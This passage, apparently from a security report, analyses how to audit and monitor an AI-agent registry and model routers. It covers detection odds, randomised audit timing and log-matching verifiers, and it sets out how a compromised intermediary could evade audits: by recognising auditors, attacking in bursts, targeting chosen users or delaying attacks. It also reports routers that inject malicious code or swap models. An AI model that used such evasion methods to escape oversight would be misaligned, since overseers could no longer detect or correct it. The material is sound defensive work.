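The value q = 1 holds only for attacks that the check was designed to reveal. If the Provider steals Bob's email address but answers every request correctly, q is zero and the audit won't detect the theft, however often it runs. The audit will also miss an attacker who deducts two contacts from an agent's budget instead of one, unless the auditor counts how many contacts the budget allows.

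Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, work out a case in which q is between zero and one. Their client hides a million random check blocks in an encrypted file, where the storage company can't tell them from data, and later asks for 1,000 at a time. These check blocks are the closest equivalent in stored data to planted requests. A dishonest company might still return a damaged block correctly some of the time, so they assume in their proof that testing a damaged block reveals the damage only one time in four (q = 0.25). If 0.5% of the blocks are damaged, αq is 0.005 × 0.25, or 0.00125. One round of 1,000 tests then has about a 71% chance of catching the company, and 12 rounds have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it.

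Audits of AI models often have a much lower q. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a company runs the model it advertises. When a company substitutes a cheaper, compressed version, the method can detect as few as 1.3% of the affected requests. In the paper's worked example, q is 1% and the company cheats on a tenth of its requests, so each audited request has a 0.001 probability of exposing it. The auditor would need about 4,600 requests for a 99% chance of at least one detection. An honest company also fails a check about once in 100,000 requests, so the auditor in the example looks for at least four detections in a day.

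*API-TAIL* (2026) reports tests of another method on services that secretly swapped the model on 10% of requests. With 200 queries, the method detected the swap between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts. If each swapped answer had been plainly wrong, 200 queries would almost certainly have exposed the service. Auditing SAGA's Provider therefore takes far fewer checks than auditing a model, as long as the checks can reveal the attack.

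### When checks are not independent

Multiplying the chances of a miss is valid only if the result of one check does not change the chance of a miss on the next. Juels and Kaliski explicitly assume in their proof that the company's answer about one block does not depend on the other blocks requested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which studies audits of services that relay requests to models, treats separate requests as independent but not the words within one answer. It therefore measures an audit by the number of requests, and a longer answer does not count as several checks.

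An attacker can break this assumption by working in bursts. Suppose the Provider corrupts everything for one second in every 100, at random times, so that the average attack rate is 1%. If the auditor sends all four checks within the same second, they will nearly always succeed or fail together, and the chance of detection per cycle is about 1% instead of 3.9%. The expected time to detection rises from 381 seconds to about 25 minutes, and the attacker corrupts about 150 ordinary requests instead of 38. Spreading the checks a few seconds apart brings the expected time most of the way back to 381 seconds. Much longer bursts would not help the attacker, because several of the spread-out checks would fall within the first burst.

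An attacker who chooses victims by account is harder to counter. Suppose the attacker corrupts every request from a random 1% of users and leaves everyone else alone. Across the whole system α is still 1%, so the formula still gives an expected detection time of 381 seconds. But an auditor with one account has a 1% chance of being a victim and finding out in the first cycle, and a 99% chance of finding nothing, however many checks they run from that account. SAGA allows each person only one account, so the auditor needs other people to run audits too. About 460 people would have to take part for a 99% chance that at least one of them is a victim.

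## Why audits must be unpredictable and look like ordinary use

The formulas for detection time hold only if the Provider treats an auditor like any other user. Laws and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tell who is auditing, so the checks are a representative sample of the Provider's behavior. An attacker who can identify auditors will answer them correctly and corrupt other people's requests, and every check will pass while the attack continues.

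An attacker may also recognise only some of the checks. Suppose they recognise a fraction r and handle those honestly. The detection probability then falls from q to q(1 − r), and the chance of detection per cycle becomes

$$s = 1-(1-\alpha q(1-r))^m$$

If r = 1, this chance is zero, however many checks the auditor runs. The table shows smaller values of r for an attacker who corrupts 30% of the requests they don't recognise as checks. It assumes ten ordinary requests per second, q = 1, and four evenly spaced checks every 15 seconds.

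| Share of checks recognised (r) | Expected time to detection | Ordinary requests corrupted by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 seconds | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 seconds | 75 |
| 0.9 | 2 minutes 5 seconds | 375 |
| 0.99 | 21 minutes | 3,750 |
| 1 | Never | No limit |

An attacker who can recognise nine in ten audits, and avoids tampering with them, corrupts ten times as many requests on average before being detected. Attacking less often does not change that average.

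The attacker will also make mistakes in the other direction and spare some ordinary requests that look like checks. If they spare a fraction u of ordinary requests, the expected number corrupted before detection is

$$\frac{\lambda\delta}{mq}\times\frac{1-u}{1-r}$$

Suppose the attacker leaves new accounts alone, which send 90% of the checks but only 5% of ordinary requests. The expected number rises from 37.5 to about 356. If new accounts also sent 90% of ordinary requests, it would stay at 37.5. Auditors therefore don't need a perfect disguise, as long as any trait that might reveal them is just as common among ordinary users.

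An average value of r can be misleading when the attacker recognises accounts rather than individual requests. If the attacker always recognises one of two auditors and never the other, r is 0.5, but the recognised auditor will never find anything and can't tell that its results don't come from an honest Provider.

### Attacks on chosen users

An attacker who targets only Bob doesn't need to recognise auditors. Checks from other people's accounts will pass, however many people run them. Laws and colleagues did not test this case, because their malicious controller attacked all users.

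Bob can run an audit from his own account, but registering test agents may not be enough. If the attacker wants to isolate Bob's calendar agent, the Provider can treat his other agents honestly. Bob should therefore include the calendar agent in the audit. He could ask two colleagues to request contact with it, one whose agent his policy admits and one whose agent the policy excludes.

Even this would miss an attack that involves only one pair of agents. If the Provider enforces Bob's policy against everyone except Mallory, every check will pass unless Mallory sends it. Detecting this attack requires seeing Mallory's own requests, which no outside auditor can do.

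### Why a fixed timetable fails

Timing can also reveal an audit. Suppose all four checks arrive within the same second, every 15 seconds. An attacker who notices the pattern can make the Provider behave honestly for that second and corrupt everything in the other 14. The Provider then corrupts 93% of ordinary requests and passes every check.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. Each move carries a fixed penalty, so each player tries to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible without moving too often.

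The defender's best schedule depends on what the attacker learns. If the attacker learns nothing during the game, the defender does best to move at regular intervals from a random starting point. No schedule with independent random gaps and the same average rate does as well. But if the attacker finds out when the defender last moved, regular intervals let the attacker move immediately after the defender each time and hold the resource almost continuously.

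The defender can remove this advantage by drawing the gaps between moves from an exponential distribution. The defender is then equally likely to move in the next second however long ago the last move was, so knowing when it happened doesn't help the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is to move at regular intervals and ignore what they have learned.

A move in this game restores control without first showing who had it, so it resembles re-imaging a machine more than auditing it. *FlipThem* describes an extension by Pham and Cid that lets players test whether they are in control before they move. The argument about timing still applies to audits, because an attacker who can predict the next check can act before it. For this reason, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, recommend auditing cloud services with unpredictable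 checks that the cloud company can't distinguish from normal requests. They leave the design of such checks to future work.

To check the Provider every 3.75 seconds on average, an auditor can pick a random number U between 0 and 1 after each check and wait −3.75 × ln U seconds. If U is 0.5, the wait is 2.6 seconds, and if U is 0.05, it is 11.2 seconds. Suppose an attacker wants to corrupt every request for one second. If checks come exactly every 3.75 seconds, the attacker can wait for one to pass and then act with no risk. With random waits, there is a 23% chance that a check arrives during that second, whenever the attacker starts.

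Random checks take longer on average than regular ones to catch an attacker who isn't watching the schedule. If an attacker starts corrupting everything at an arbitrary moment, regular checks catch them after 1.9 seconds on average and never later than 3.75. Random checks take 3.75 seconds on average, and about 7% of the time they take more than ten. The longer delay is a small drawback for an auditor, because a compromised Provider receives every check and has many chances to learn a timetable.

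### When a regular schedule is still useful

Regulators face a similar choice. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches between high and low. Effort makes high quality more likely, and each inspection reveals the current quality but costs the regulator money. If inspections are mainly meant to make the firm put in effort, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection tomorrow no matter how recent the last one was. An announced date would encourage the firm to improve just before the inspection and slacken afterwards.

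If the regulator mainly wants information, and the firm has good reasons of its own to maintain quality, scheduled reviews are better, because an inspection soon after the previous one would reveal little new. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection and aircraft safety as an example of scheduled inspection. A restaurant can clean up before a visit it expects, but knowing the inspection date doesn't make an aircraft part any less worn. The US aviation regulator requires one type of check every 400 to 600 flight hours.

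By the same reasoning, a regular schedule is suitable for finding innocent faults in the Provider, because a fault such as a broken connection that stops revocations from taking effect doesn't depend on when the auditor looks. A daily test finds such a fault within about a day, whereas random tests with the same average frequency would sometimes leave it undetected for several days. An operator can run regular tests for faults and random ones for attacks.

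When both effort and information matter, Varas and colleagues recommend a fixed pause after each inspection, followed by random inspections. The pause makes sense for quality that changes slowly, but a controller can turn malicious between requests, so a guaranteed pause after each check would give the attacker a safe period.

Regular moves can also defeat an attacker if they are frequent enough. Bowers and colleagues give an example in which control of an email account is worth $2 a day and stealing its password costs $20. If the owner changes the password more than once every ten days, the attacker can't recover the cost and does best to give up. This is unlikely to work for the Provider, because corrupting one more request takes a compromised controller a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing.

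Even an unscheduled check can be predictable if it always follows the same event. Owners who test a revocation will probably do so straight away, so an attacker could block all contact with the revoked agent for ten minutes and then make it reachable again. The auditor should therefore repeat the test at a random time over the following hours or days.

### Routers that attack only some of the time

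Some real intermediaries already attack selectively. Liu and colleagues studied 428 model routers, including 28 they paid to access through online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed summary of the study, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on realistic tasks in an isolated environment. They carried out every action the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as inserting malicious code only if it replaced an action with a command or software package under an attacker's control.

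Seventeen routers used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. Two of the nine did so only under certain conditions. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only sessions with particular characteristics.

Two is probably an undercount, because the researchers would have counted a router as clean if their tests didn't happen to meet its condition.

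A ten-request test would have found nothing wrong with the router that waited for 50 requests. An auditor who sends the Provider four checks every 15 seconds would get past such a delay in about three minutes, or sooner if the Provider counts every request within a check. An auditor who opens a new account for each short test to avoid recognition might never get past it. Old accounts with a normal history are more useful, even though the attacker has had longer to study them.

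Waiting longer would not have exposed the other router, because it attacked only sessions that met certain conditions. To find such conditions, an auditor has to imitate the different ways people use the service. An audit that always registers the same kind of agent with the same kind of policy tests only how the Provider treats that kind of user.

### When the correct answer is only statistical

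Even if an intermediary treats everyone alike, an audit can miss an attack when a wrong answer doesn't clearly stand out. Wu and colleagues had this problem when they tested 20 relays that offered Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both. They asked each relay 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, five times each, and compared its accuracy with the official service's.

To estimate how much substitution this comparison would detect, they mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper models and repeated the comparison 1,000 times for each mixture. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that flagged a difference.

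| Advertised model | Cheaper substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% |

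A relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's would pass 96% of the time. These percentages make detection look somewhat easier than it is, because Wu and colleagues chose questions that these substitutes tended to get wrong. They also did not test a relay that recognises the questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Keeping the questions private, as they did with their complete list, makes the questions harder to recognise.

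In their second round of tests, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model changed status: five were no longer different enough to flag, and two were newly flagged. Six changed status when they applied the same statistical correction to both rounds. Some of these changes were probably noise, since three of the five that lost a flag had shown only small differences. They did not retest the official service against itself, so we don't know how many flags would change by chance.

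At least one change looks real. A relay that had matched the official Astra service in the first round was about 25 percentage points less accurate in the second. It sometimes answered questions as if recent events had not happened, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. This would make sense if the relay had begun sending some of its traffic to a model with older knowledge. An auditor who had tested it only in the first round would have missed the problem.

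Wu and colleagues also asked the relays for code and setup instructions, and confirmed no harmful additions in 3,332 responses. If responses are independent and a fraction p of them contain an addition that the review would confirm, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3332, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.09%. They therefore give 0.09% as an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the rate of such additions for requests of this kind.

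The limit applies to all the responses together and is much weaker for any one relay. Each relay supplied at most about 200 responses, so a relay with a clean record could still be altering up to 1.5% of its responses. The limit also does not cover attacks that depend on long sessions, secret keys or tool use, because the test requests involved none of these.

The zero is compatible with the nine malicious routers that Liu and colleagues found among 428. At that rate, 2.1%, a random group of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The relays in the smaller study were not a random sample. Wu and colleagues excluded many of the informal services that Liu and colleagues tested, which makes a zero even less surprising.

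### Disguising an audit of SAGA

Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the normal client software and public interface and avoid special credentials or unusual account details. Their network addresses, encryption settings and request headers should match those of other users. They should run randomly chosen checks at random but realistic times, and hide among a large group of similar users.

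These precautions disguise the sender of a request better than the request itself. Nobody has measured how easily a malicious Provider could pick out an auditor, but judging by SAGA's rules, the basic audit cycle would probably be conspicuous. Each cycle registers five agents, so an auditor who runs it every 15 seconds registers 28,800 agents a day, while few ordinary users would register more than a handful.

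The auditor can avoid most of these registrations by using the same agents for many contact checks and adding one-time keys when they run low, as ordinary owners do. Only the revocation check uses up an agent. If 100 people share the contact checks, each needs to run only one every 12 or 13 minutes to maintain the original rate of two every 15 seconds.

Ownership can also reveal an audit, because SAGA links every agent to its owner and the Provider can see when both agents in a check belong to the same person. People may well want their own agents to talk to each other, but hardly anyone would forbid it and then have one agent try to contact the other. Two auditors can make the check look more natural by using one agent each. Revoking an agent seconds after registering it will also attract attention, so the auditor should keep it in normal use for a few days first.

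Invalid test registrations are harder to disguise because invalid registrations are probably rare in normal use. An auditor can imitate someone who makes a mistake during the identity check, but this may not expose an attacker who only wants to admit an accomplice. The attacker can agree on an email address with the accomplice beforehand and correctly reject everyone else who fails the check. The audit will then catch only attackers who admit unverified users more widely.

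SAGA's limit of one account per person also makes it hard to replace an auditor whom the attacker has recognised. Someone testing a commercial relay can usually open another account, but a new auditor account in SAGA requires another real person, so a company with 50 employees has at most 50 auditors. Re-imaging the Provider would not restore the auditors' anonymity if the attacker had already copied a list of them. An alarm may even help the attacker compile that list, because the attacker can see which requests came just before it.

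In SAGA, however, an ordinary user can audit from an everyday account. If the attacker leaves that whole account alone to avoid detection, the audit finds nothing, but it still protects the user's real agents. The attacker could still treat test agents and real agents differently, which is another reason to audit real agents too.

Users can avoid having to disguise tests by checking some real requests afterwards. If the Provider refuses Alice's agent, Alice can ask Bob whether his policy should have admitted it and whether he had keys left. Bob can also check the agents that contact his own against a copy of his policy. The attacker can't recognise these requests as tests, because nobody intended them as tests when they were sent.

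## How a monitor matches traffic against stored state

Alice and Bob can check a real request afterwards, but only by comparing what each knows. The Provider's operator can check every request without asking them, because SAGA's protocol specifies how each request should change the database. If Bob revokes an agent and the Provider reports success, the database should list that agent as revoked. If Alice's agent receives a one-time key for Bob's, the database should hold one key fewer. Laws and colleagues base their provider-side monitor, SAGA-MON, on these rules. The monitor sends no requests of its own, so an attacker has no tests to recognise. It also monitors every user's requests, including Mallory's.

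### What the monitor records

The monitor collects logs, and a trusted program called the verifier compares them. The verifier needs a complete record of the requests that reach the Provider and the answers sent back. The controller can't supply this record, because a compromised controller would leave out whatever the attacker wanted to hide. Laws and colleagues suggest two other ways to get the record.

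One option is to have a trusted component copy the decrypted traffic just before it reaches the controller. This component could be the web server, the CGI layer that passes requests from the web server to the Provider's program, or a sidecar (a small proxy that runs beside the program and handles its traffic).

The other method is to record the encrypted traffic on the network and have the Provider hand over its session keys, the temporary keys that protect each TLS connection. If a compromised Provider withheld a key or supplied a false one, the recording would fail to decrypt, because the client had already encrypted its messages with the real key. The operator would treat this failure as a sign of compromise.

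The verifier also needs the database's contents, which it reads directly from the files on the database replicas' disks. An ordinary query would go through the database's own software, which may return false data. In one of the 16 attacks, a malicious database returns a false contact policy whenever the controller reads the policy, though the stored version is correct.

The operator can also record the traffic between the controller and the database, mainly to find out which of the two is at fault.

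### The two rules

Laws and colleagues call a request together with its answer an action, and what the controller sends to the database as a result a change. Let $a_i$ be the i-th action, $c_i$ the matching change, and $D_{i-1}$ the state of the database just before the action. $\Delta^*(a_i)$ is the change that the action should cause, and $R^*$ is the answer that the protocol requires. An honest Provider satisfies two rules:

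$$\text{id}(a_i)=\text{id}(c_i)\quad\text{and}\quad c_i=\Delta^*(a_i)$$

$$\text{res}(a_i)=R^*(D_{i-1},\ \text{req}(a_i))$$

The first rule requires each action to have a change with the same identifier and the right content. The second requires each answer to be correct for the database's state at that moment.

A change can take a moment to appear in the log, so the verifier allows a short window, W, for it to arrive. With this allowance, the first rule becomes two:

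$$\forall a\ \exists!\,c \text{ within } W:\ \text{id}(a)=\text{id}(c)\ \text{and}\ c=\Delta^*(a)$$

$$\forall c\ \exists!\,a \text{ within } W:\ \text{id}(c)=\text{id}(a)$$

The symbol ∃! means "there is exactly one". An action with no matching change is a suppressed request, and a change with no matching action is an injected one. Requiring exactly one match also prevents the controller from making a second change under the identifier of a request that Bob sent.

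The rule as written covers every action, but a refused contact request should not change the stored state. The algorithm therefore checks for a change only when the Provider has reported success.

### The algorithm

Each client request automatically receives a unique identifier, which stays with it all the way to the database. The verifier starts with a copy of the database's state, D, and goes through the actions and changes in order.

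1. It takes the next action. If the Provider reported success, the verifier scans forward through the changes for the same identifier. Once it finds the match, it flags any changes it passed on the way as injected.
2. If it finds no match, it stops and tries again on the next pass. Once W has run out, it flags the action as suppressed and moves on.
3. If it finds a match, it compares the content. After a registration, the stored record must equal the one in the request. After an owner's edit, the record must differ from the old one in exactly the way the owner asked. After a contact request, exactly one key must be gone and the count of contacts must have moved by one.
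4. It checks each access decision against D. An approved contact must have satisfied the policy, the budget and the supply of keys. A refused contact must have failed at least one of them.
5. It applies the change to D, so that it judges the next action against the updated state.

Suppose Bob's calendar agent has ten keys and a policy that admits Alice's agent and excludes Mallory's. Bob also owns an agent called Notes. The verifier reads the following entries.

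| ID | Request | Answer | Change in the database | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Alice's agent asks for Bob's calendar agent | Details and one key | Keys fall from 10 to 9; one contact counted for Alice's agent | Correct |
| 102 | Bob revokes Notes | Success | None | Suppressed |
| 777 | None | None | Deletes all the keys of Dave's email agent | Injected |
| 103 | Bob gives Carol's agent a budget of 3 | Success | Budget becomes 30 | Altered |
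| 104 | Mallory's agent asks for Bob's calendar agent | Details and one key | Keys fall from 9 to 8; one contact counted for Mallory's agent | Wrong access decision |

The verifier matches request 101 immediately. It finds no change for request 102, waits until the waiting period W ends, and flags the revocation as suppressed. While looking for the change that matches request 103, it comes across change 777, which no client requested, and then finds that the budget for 103 is 30 instead of 3.

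Entry 104 satisfies the first rule because the change matches what an approved contact should cause. The verifier catches it only by looking up the policy in D, which excludes Mallory. It has to use the policy in force when the Provider made its decision. If Bob had changed the policy to admit Mallory a minute later, the current database would make that wrong decision look correct.

In Laws and colleagues' pseudocode, the verifier updates D with the change it found, even if that change was wrong. After entry 103, D therefore contains a budget of 30, and the verifier will accept Carol's fourth contact. This matters little if the operator re-images the Provider at the first alarm. But if the verifier instead applied the change Bob requested, D would still record what the database should contain, and the operator could use it to repair the data.

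The pseudocode also covers only successes and refusals, so it has nothing to check if the Provider never answers Bob's revocation. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes Orochi, a system that checks a web application on an untrusted server by running the recorded requests again and comparing the results with the recorded answers. Before it starts, Orochi confirms that every request has exactly one answer or a recorded reason for having none, such as a client that disconnected. SAGA-MON could make the same check to catch unanswered requests.

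Some refusals include a reason that the monitor can't confirm from the records. *TNIC* (2025), which describes a similar log-based check, gives the example of a faulty storage machine that reports a full disk. A verifier with access to the machine's disk can disprove this, but the messages alone are not enough.

### Requests that overlap

The algorithm relies on the controller and the database keeping requests in the same order. A server that handles several clients at once, as the prototype did, can easily lose that order. Suppose request 201 arrives before 202, but the database stores 202 first. While looking for 201, the verifier passes 202 and flags it as injected. It then looks ahead for 202, finds nothing, and flags it as suppressed, so an honest Provider has caused two false alarms.

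The windowed rules require only a match within W, not the same order. A verifier could therefore look up each identifier directly and label a change as injected only if it found no matching request within W.

Access decisions are harder to check, because the right answer can depend on which request came first. Suppose Bob's agent has one key left, and Alice's and Carol's agents ask for it at almost the same time. Alice's request arrives first, but the Provider finishes Carol's first and refuses Alice's. A verifier that goes strictly by arrival order will treat the refusal as incorrect.

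Tan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two overlapping requests and two values that start at 0. Each request sets its own value to 1 and then reads the other's. Depending on the timing, the two reads can return 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, but never 0 and 0. A verifier that treats each request as a single step wrongly rejects 1 and 1, while one that allows the steps to interleave but checks each value's log separately wrongly accepts 0 and 0.

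The solution is to draw a graph of all the arrivals, answers and database operations, with an arrow from each event to those that must come after it. If the arrows form a loop, no possible order is consistent with the record, and the verifier rejects it. This method would accept the Provider's refusal of Alice if her request overlapped with Carol's. If the Provider had refused Alice before Carol's request arrived, no order would be consistent with the refusal, and the alarm would be justified. An attacker could still choose which of the overlapping requests wins.

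### Finding the part at fault

An outside auditor often can't tell whether the controller or the database has failed, but the operator can if the optional recording of traffic between them is available. The table applies this to the four faults in the example.

| Fault | The controller is responsible if | The database is responsible if |
|---|---|---|
| 102, suppressed | It never sent the revocation | It received the revocation and did not store it |
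| 777, injected | It sent the deletion | It deleted the keys without any instruction |
| 103, altered | It sent a budget of 30 | It received 3 and stored 30 |
| 104, wrong access decision | It received the true policy and ignored it | It returned a false policy |

The operator can then re-image only the part that failed.

### How far to trust the recordings

Laws and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the verifier. The cloud operator runs the verifier, so users who distrust the operator gain little from it. The assumption is also weak if an insider at the cloud company, a threat the researchers consider, can reach the verifier's machine. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem in their main example, where a company records the traffic at the edge of its own network, outside the cloud. A company whose employees are the Provider's only users could do the same.

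The capture point must also be out of the attacker's reach, and a sidecar may not be. Istio is widely used software for managing traffic between programs in a cluster. Its *Security Model* places a sidecar in the same trust boundary as the program it serves. A compromised program can tamper with its sidecar, so the document advises readers to assume that the attacker controls both. Istio also offers a separate proxy that serves the whole machine. This is safer, but an attacker who takes over the machine controls that proxy too. A web server on a different machine is therefore a better place to record traffic.

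Computers can send their session keys to the monitor, which avoids the need for a trusted proxy. Wilkens, Haas and colleagues (2021), in *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring*, built a working version in which the monitor uses these keys to decrypt a copy of the traffic. When the monitor held traffic back for 40 milliseconds to let the keys arrive, it could decrypt 99.99% of connections. At ten new connections per second, it would fail to decrypt about one every 17 minutes. Treating each failure as an attack would cause frequent false alarms, so the verifier should keep the recording and allow more time for a missing key.

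The keys are also dangerous to collect. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines the standard file format for logging them and forbids its use in production systems. Anyone who has the keys to an active connection can alter its messages as well as read them, so the verifier would become another intermediary capable of tampering. The Provider could reduce this risk by releasing each key only after the connection closes, but this would delay detection.

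In their prototype, Laws and colleagues took a shortcut by querying the database from an approved network address instead of reading its disk. This did no harm in their detection experiment, where only the controller was malicious, but it means the experiment did not test the monitor against a malicious database. Such a database could recognise the verifier's address and return the expected records to it while giving the controller false ones.

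An honest verifier can also get misleading results from its queries. The prototype used the RethinkDB database, and RethinkDB's *Consistency guarantees* warns that a query may not run as a single step. A query that reads the same record twice can get different values if another client changes the record between reads. A verifier querying a busy database might therefore combine values from different moments and report a fault that never existed.

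Even perfect recordings don't prove that a request came from the right person. In another of the 16 attacks, the controller steals Bob's password. The attacker can then log in as Bob and add Mallory to his policy, and the request and the change will match. Tan and colleagues exclude this kind of attack by assuming that the server can't cause clients to send false requests.

### When the Raft leader lies

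The verifier must also decide which replica's log to believe. Laws and colleagues accept the version that a quorum has committed. They argue that Raft guarantees a single such version, but this guarantee holds only if replicas fail by crashing. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how one malicious leader can break it.

Suppose a database has five replicas and only the leader is malicious. The leader sends two of the honest replicas Bob's revocation of Notes, and sends the other two a different entry that leaves Notes active. Each pair forms a quorum of three with the leader, so each pair treats its version as final. The verifier then looks for three logs that agree. The honest replicas are split two against two, so the version the verifier accepts depends on the leader's log.

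This is possible because two quorums may have only one replica in common. With 2f+1 replicas and quorums of f+1, the overlap can be as small as

$$(f+1)+(f+1)-(2f+1)=1$$

A malicious replica will accept two different entries for the same place in the log, so any two quorums must share at least one honest replica, which won't. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) gives the numbers for PBFT, a protocol that tolerates up to f malicious replicas by using 3f+1 replicas and quorums of 2f+1. Two of these quorums share at least 2(2f+1) − (3f+1) = f+1 replicas. Since at most f replicas are malicious, at least one shared replica must be honest.

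The malicious replica doesn't have to be the leader. Tang and colleagues also describe one that helps commit an entry and then votes for a new leader whose log lacks that entry. The new leader, though honest, can then commit a different entry in its place.

SAGA-MON can still detect a split log once the Provider acts on the false version. For example, if the leader shows the verifier the revocation but the Provider still hands out keys for Notes, the first such contact will contradict D.

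A lying leader in the controller is more dangerous if the verifier takes its list of actions from the controller's Raft log, as the formal analysis by Laws and colleagues does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRM-Raft* that followers check an entry's position and the leader's term of office but not the entry's content. The leader could change Carol's budget from 3 to 30 before sending out the entry. Every controller replica would then record 30, the database would store 30, and the two logs would agree. Only a recording made before requests reach the controller would still contain the 3, so the verifier should take its actions from there.

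The simplest repair for the database is to compare all the logs instead of accepting the majority version. Honest replicas in a working Raft system never commit different entries at the same position, though some may lag behind. Any conflict between committed entries therefore means at least one replica has broken the protocol or an attacker has tampered with its log.

Signatures can show which one. In the design by Tang and colleagues, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that also covers the previous entry's hash:

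$$h_i=\text{Hash}(i\,\|\,\text{payload}_i\,\|\,h_{i-1})$$

The symbol ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. The leader signs the hash of each entry it proposes, and the other replicas sign the entries they store and the votes they cast. If a leader signs two conflicting entries in the same term, the signatures are proof that it broke the protocol. The researchers prove that whenever honest replicas commit conflicting entries, their method identifies at least one replica responsible. In their tests, the method reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's peak throughput.

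This method detects a split log only after the split has happened, and it does not prove that an entry matches what the client requested. Zhang and colleagues add another signature so that followers can detect when a leader has changed an entry, but they do not claim to stop every kind of dishonest leader. Ruling out conflicting logs requires a protocol like PBFT.

### Relays without a database

A router that carries an agent's conversation with a model has no register to compare with its traffic. Laws and colleagues did not design SAGA-MON for such routers, but its verifier would presumably compare what enters the router with what leaves it.

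*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what an honest router does. It receives a request with a credential that it issued itself, replaces that with the credential of an account at the model company, forwards the request, and passes the response back. If T stands for the permitted edits, the rules become

$$\text{request out}=T(\text{request in}),\qquad \text{response out}=\text{response in}$$

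A request that enters but never leaves has been suppressed, one that leaves without having entered has been injected, and any difference beyond T is an alteration. If the router also converts responses between formats, the second rule needs a list of permitted edits too.

The verifier would compare two copies of a single response, so unlike an auditor, it would not need to know the correct answer to any question.

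To detect a substituted response, the monitor would need plain-text recordings from both sides of the router. A company that runs its own router can arrange this with a trusted proxy on each side. A customer of someone else's router sees only one side and can't tell a genuine response from a substitute. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the model company sign its responses, much as mail servers sign outgoing email. The agent could then detect an altered response without a monitor, provided the model company cooperates and the router leaves signed content unchanged in normal operation. If the router drops the response, the agent has no signature to check and can only notice that no answer has come.

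## How long the monitor should wait before raising an alarm

Suppose Bob revokes his agent Notes, the Provider reports success, and the database log shows no matching change. The controller may have discarded the revocation, or the record may still be on its way from a database across the country. The verifier's waiting time, the window W, must be long enough for a delayed record to arrive, or the verifier will accuse an honest Provider, but a longer wait lets an attacker do more damage before the alarm.

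### Why the monitor needs a deadline

Without a deadline, the rule would be that every successful request must eventually have a matching record. No log could show that the Provider had broken this rule, because the missing record could still arrive later. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) gives the same reason why no finite series of observations can refute the rule that every request is eventually granted.

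*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) works out which rules a monitor can settle from a finite record. If the rule is that a bad state never occurs, the monitor can report a violation as soon as that state appears, since nothing later can undo it. In other cases, the record so far does not show whether the rule holds.

A deadline lets the monitor observe a missing record as a violation. Once W has passed without a record, the Provider has broken the rule, even if the record turns up later. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes the general point that a promise that something will happen within a certain time behaves much like a promise that something bad will never happen.

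The verifier has to wait for the deadline only when detecting suppressed requests. If the controller changes Carol's budget from 3 to 30, the verifier can detect the error as soon as the record arrives. It can check a refused contact even sooner because there is no record to wait for.

A missing record can still delay these other checks, because the verifier stops there until its next pass. The pseudocode by Laws and colleagues doesn't specify when the clock for W starts. If it starts only when the verifier reaches the request, the waits add up. With W at 100 milliseconds, a controller that suppressed 30 requests a second would cause three seconds of waiting every second, and the verifier would keep falling further behind. Starting the clock when the Provider answers avoids this, because the waits then overlap.

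### Choosing W from the usual delay

Laws and colleagues choose W from the delays that an honest Provider would produce. They assume that these delays follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Most delays are then close to the typical value, with a longer tail on the slow side. If F(W) is the fraction of honest records that arrive within W, the false-alarm rate per request is

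$$FP(W)=1-F(W)$$

The operator picks an acceptable rate ε and sets W so that only that fraction of honest records arrives later:

$$W=F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

The distribution has two parameters, μ and σ. Laws and colleagues describe them as the mean and standard deviation of the delay, but in the standard formula they are the mean and standard deviation of its natural logarithm. The difference is large. Anyone who entered 62 milliseconds directly as μ would get a typical delay of about 27 quadrillion years. An operator who has measured a mean delay m and a standard deviation s can convert them:

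$$\sigma^2=\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{m^2}\right),\qquad \mu=\ln m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The window is then

$$W=e^{\mu+z\sigma}$$

where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability ε.

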